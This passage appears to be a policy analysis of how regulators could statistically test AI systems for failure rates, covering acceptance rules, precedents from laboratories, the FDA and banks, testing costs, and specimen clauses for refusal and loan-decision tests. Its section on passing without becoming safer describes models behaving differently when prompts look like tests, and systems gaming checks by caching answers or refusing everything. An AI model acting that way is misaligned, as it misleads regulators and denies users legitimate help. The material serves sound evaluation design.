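Suppose the law limits a system's failure rate to 1%, and a system passes if it has no failures in 300 independent runs, each with a different prompt drawn at random. A system with a 1% failure rate passes 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). One with a 0.1% rate passes 74.1% of the time, so the test rejects about a quarter of systems whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a failure rate of about 0.017%, or roughly 1 in 5,800.

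Allowing one failure in the same 300 runs rescues most of the good systems but passes far more bad ones. A longer test can keep false passes at 5% while reducing false fails:

| Acceptance rule | Chance of passing at a 1% failure rate | Chance of passing at 0.1% | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 | 4.9% | 74.1% | 300 |
| At most one in 300 | 19.8% | 96.3% | 300 |
| At most one in 473 | 5.0% | 91.8% | 473 |
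| At most two in 628 | 5.0% | 97.4% | 628 |
| None in 311, or one in 311 and then none in 311 more | 5.0% | 90.0% | 311 or 622 |

The last rule has two stages. A system passes if it has no failures in the first stage, fails if it has two or more, and goes on to the second stage if it has exactly one. A system with a 0.1% failure rate needs 382 runs on average, about a fifth fewer than in the 473-run test. The rule passes good systems nearly as often as that test does.

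Testing in stages works only if the tester fixes the stages in advance. If a developer can repeat the 300-run test and submit the best of three attempts, a system with a 1% failure rate passes 14% of the time. Regular retesting, by contrast, makes a reliable system more likely to fail. A system with a constant failure rate of 0.1% that takes the 300-run test every month has a 97% chance of failing the test at least once in a year. If the test instead allows up to two failures in 628 runs, the chance is 27%.

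Grading errors also matter more when the limit is low. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, even a perfect system has only a 22% chance of passing the 300-run test. If the grader misses a fifth of the harmful answers, a system with a 1% failure rate passes 9% of the time instead of 5%. People therefore need to check the answers the grader flags and at least a sample of the others.

### What other fields do when they measure twice

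ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes repeatability within one laboratory, with the same operator and equipment, from reproducibility between laboratories that use the same method on identical samples. For each, the standard defines a limit of about 2.8 times the standard deviation, and the difference between two results should stay within that limit 95% of the time.

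A regulator could calculate the same kind of limit for safety tests. If a model fails 1% of the time and two testers each try 1,000 new prompts, the standard deviation of each result is 0.31 percentage points, so their results should usually differ by less than 0.9 points. A bigger gap would suggest the testers used different settings or graders. The analogy fails when the regulator wants to know about other prompts. A water sample can represent the rest of a well-mixed tank, but a model's response to a prompt about explosives is weak evidence of how it would respond to one about poisons.

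Medical laboratories spread repeated measurements over time. A common design from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute has a laboratory measure each sample twice per session, in two sessions a day, for 20 days, which gives 80 results per sample. The same schedule would suit language models, whose results can also shift from one day to the next. For tests with a yes-or-no result, laboratories concentrate on samples near the cutoff, where the result is most likely to change. An auditor of a loan system should likewise include many borderline applications. But a laboratory can cover the whole range of a blood sugar test with a few concentrations, because good results at a low and a high level are some evidence about the levels in between, whereas a tester has no such scale on which to place every possible prompt.

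Breath-alcohol rules are useful because they specify in advance what happens when two results differ. California requires two breath samples with results within 0.02 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood of each other. In Britain, the police take two samples and use the lower result. Agreement is good evidence here because the suspect has only one alcohol level at the time, and technicians can check the instrument against a known standard. No such standard exists for most loan applications. Copying the British rule would also do little for fairness. If a bank ran each application twice and used the better result, an applicant with a 50% chance of approval on each run would have a 75% chance overall, but the decision would still depend on luck.

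The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering repeated runs for testing medical devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose a policy change. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, lists ten things that a test might cover. One is reliability, which testers would examine with repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered inputs and long conversations. The testers would set acceptance criteria beforehand, but the FDA asks for advice on sample sizes instead of suggesting any.

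In its paper, the FDA recognises the limits of testing better than the older precedents do. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA writes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" and compares the problem to licensing doctors, whom nobody examines on every case they will meet. It also suggests comparing a device with a typical clinician, which would give regulators a way to set a failure limit. The comparison with doctors is weaker because examiners have long experience of how exam results relate to a doctor's later work, but much less experience with language models, which can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy variant of another.

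The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance, along with how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. This is a good template for a retesting rule, but a manufacturer can't easily plan for changes that another company makes to the underlying model. The August paper includes a question about how to handle such changes. The FDA has made AI one of its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

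American banks have had guidance on testing statistical models since 2011, and three federal agencies replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to validate models, usually before first use, then monitor them and compare their outputs with what happened. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors. Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about these systems.

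Even if the guidance covered language models, comparing outputs with outcomes would reveal only some errors. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Open-ended advice may have no recorded outcome.

### What the runs would cost

Repeating a test is cheap for short answers and expensive for agents. The table below shows the estimated cost of a short-answer test, based on the prices Hugging Face quoted in April 2026 for two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1. The estimate assumes 500 prompts of 200 tokens each, answers of 300 tokens each, and a grader that has the same price, reads 1,000 tokens and writes 50. The agent figures come from published test costs.

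| What the tester runs | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 short answers, cheap model | $0.13 | $0.65 | $1.30 | $13 |
| 500 short answers, expensive model | $22 | $111 | $221 | $2,213 |
| One agent task of average cost | $1.84 | $9.20 | $18 | $184 |
| One long agent task | $475 | $2,375 | $4,750 | $47,500 |
| All of GAIA, most expensive agent | $2,829 | $14,145 | $28,290 | $282,900 |

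The cost of the average agent task comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine tests. The long task is reproducing a machine-learning paper from scratch in PaperBench, a test that costs about $9,500 for 20 papers. These figures are rough guides because prices and models change quickly. If the expensive model also wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each short answer, one run of the 500 prompts would cost about $210 instead of $22.

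At these prices, 300 runs would cost about $13 for short answers from the expensive model, $550 for average agent tasks and $142,500 for long ones. A regulator could reasonably require hundreds of runs for a refusal test but not for a research agent. For long tasks, it might have to accept a weaker claim. Fifty-nine runs without a failure would cost about $28,000 and show that the failure rate is below 5%.

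Shortened tests don't solve this problem. Hugging Face describes one method that cut a general knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. That error is small enough for a rough ranking of models, but it is twice a 1% failure limit. For agent tests, the best available method cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

The cost also affects who can check a developer's results. Hugging Face warns that independent testers such as universities and government institutes are reaching the limits of their budgets before the limits of their technical ability. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could run tests and maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Developers could fund this by paying a fee to the regulator, which would choose the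 tester so that developers couldn't pick a lenient one.

### How to pass without becoming safer

A developer could pass an agreement test by storing answers and returning them when a prompt is repeated, although a user who changed one word would still get a newly generated answer. To prevent this, the tester can add a different irrelevant detail to each run, such as a reference number, and use prompts the developer has never seen. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends keeping test questions or answers private so that models can't learn them in training.

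Another way is to test under settings that customers don't get, such as temperature zero with a fixed seed. The FDA's paper would avoid this by testing "the final user-facing device, as configured" (quoted by Innolitics), instead of the model alone. A tester could also open an ordinary customer account and repeat part of the test without warning. If the official test had no failures in 300 runs and the unannounced one had six, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 1.5% of the time. The law would have to protect these testers, since providers may close accounts that send harmful requests.

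A model can also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, even if the developer did nothing to encourage it. The international network warns that this may happen even when the model's answer contains no mention of a test. Prompts based on real requests are harder to recognise as tests than artificial ones.

The simplest way to game a repeated-measurement test is to refuse everything. Hugging Face notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. A refusal test should therefore include legitimate requests on similar subjects and limit how many of them the system may refuse. The FDA's paper also treats excessive refusal as a failure. A test of decisions about individuals should similarly include cases in which changing a fact should change the decision.

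### Two specimen clauses

The following clauses show how a regulator could combine these rules. All the numbers are illustrative. The first clause is for a refusal test, with instructions for making explosives as the example:

1. An independent tester draws 628 requests for such instructions at random from a private collection, and sends each one once through the service that customers use. No more than two answers may give dangerous help. Two people who don't work for the provider read every answer.
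2. The tester sends another 20 requests 93 times each, with a new irrelevant detail every time. No request may obtain dangerous help more than once.
3. The tester sends 300 legitimate requests on related subjects, such as mining safety. The system may refuse no more than eight.
4. The provider registers the test beforehand and publishes every result. It repeats the test after any change to the model, its instructions, its safety filters or the serving software. A system that fails must change before it can take the test again, with new requests.

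| Illustrative number | Reason |
|---|---|
| 628 requests, at most two failures | A system with a 1% failure rate passes 5% of the time, and one with a 0.1% rate passes 97% of the time |
| 93 runs, at most one failure | The test has a 95% chance of catching a request that succeeds on 5% of runs |
| 20 repeated requests | A system that fails every request 0.1% of the time has only an 8% chance of failing this part |
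| 300 legitimate requests, at most eight refusals | A system that refuses 5% of them, the maximum in China's 2024 document, passes 3% of the time |
| Two readers | Each can catch the other's mistakes, and at two minutes per answer the work takes each of them about 21 hours |

The 1% limit is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and it can't be calculated. If people sent 10,000 such requests a year, the limit would permit 100 dangerous answers, so a regulator might want a lower one for more dangerous subjects. Each extra part of the test also gives a good system another chance to fail. A system that fails 0.1% of the time and refuses 1% of legitimate requests would pass all three parts about 90% of the time. If it refused 2% of legitimate requests, it would pass 76% of the time. The 2,788 runs would cost about $120 at the higher prices above, far less than the readers' time.

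The second clause is for decisions about individuals, with personal loans as the example:

1. An independent auditor runs recent applications through the system until it has approved 200 and rejected 200. The auditor then runs all 400 again with the same facts in a different order. No more than three decisions may change.
2. The auditor prepares 100 pairs of applications that differ in one fact that should change the decision, such as debts above the bank's limit. The system must decide both applications correctly in at least 96 pairs.
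3. In use, the bank runs each application five times, with the facts in different orders. If all five results agree, the bank may act on them. Otherwise, a person who has not seen the results decides.
4. The bank keeps a record of every run and repeats the audit after any change to the system.

| Illustrative number | Reason |
|---|---|
| 400 applications, at most three changes | A system that changes 2% of its decisions passes 4% of the time, and one that changes 0.5% passes 86% of the time |
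| 200 approvals and 200 rejections | If approvals are rare, an ordinary sample has too few to show how often successful applicants would lose their loan on another run |
| 100 pairs, at least 96 correct | A system that gets 10% of pairs wrong passes 2% of the time, and one that gets 2% wrong passes 95% of the time |
| Five runs in use | An applicant with a 50% chance on each run has a 94% chance of getting mixed results and a human decision, compared with 50% for two runs |

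The 2% limit is again a judgement. It allows at most 1 decision in 50 to change on another run, a stricter standard than the complaint systems in Priest's study could meet. It also keeps human review affordable, because if two runs disagree on 2% of applications, five runs will give mixed results on at most 5%. With 2,000 tokens per application and 500 per answer, five runs on one application would cost about 34 cents at the higher prices.
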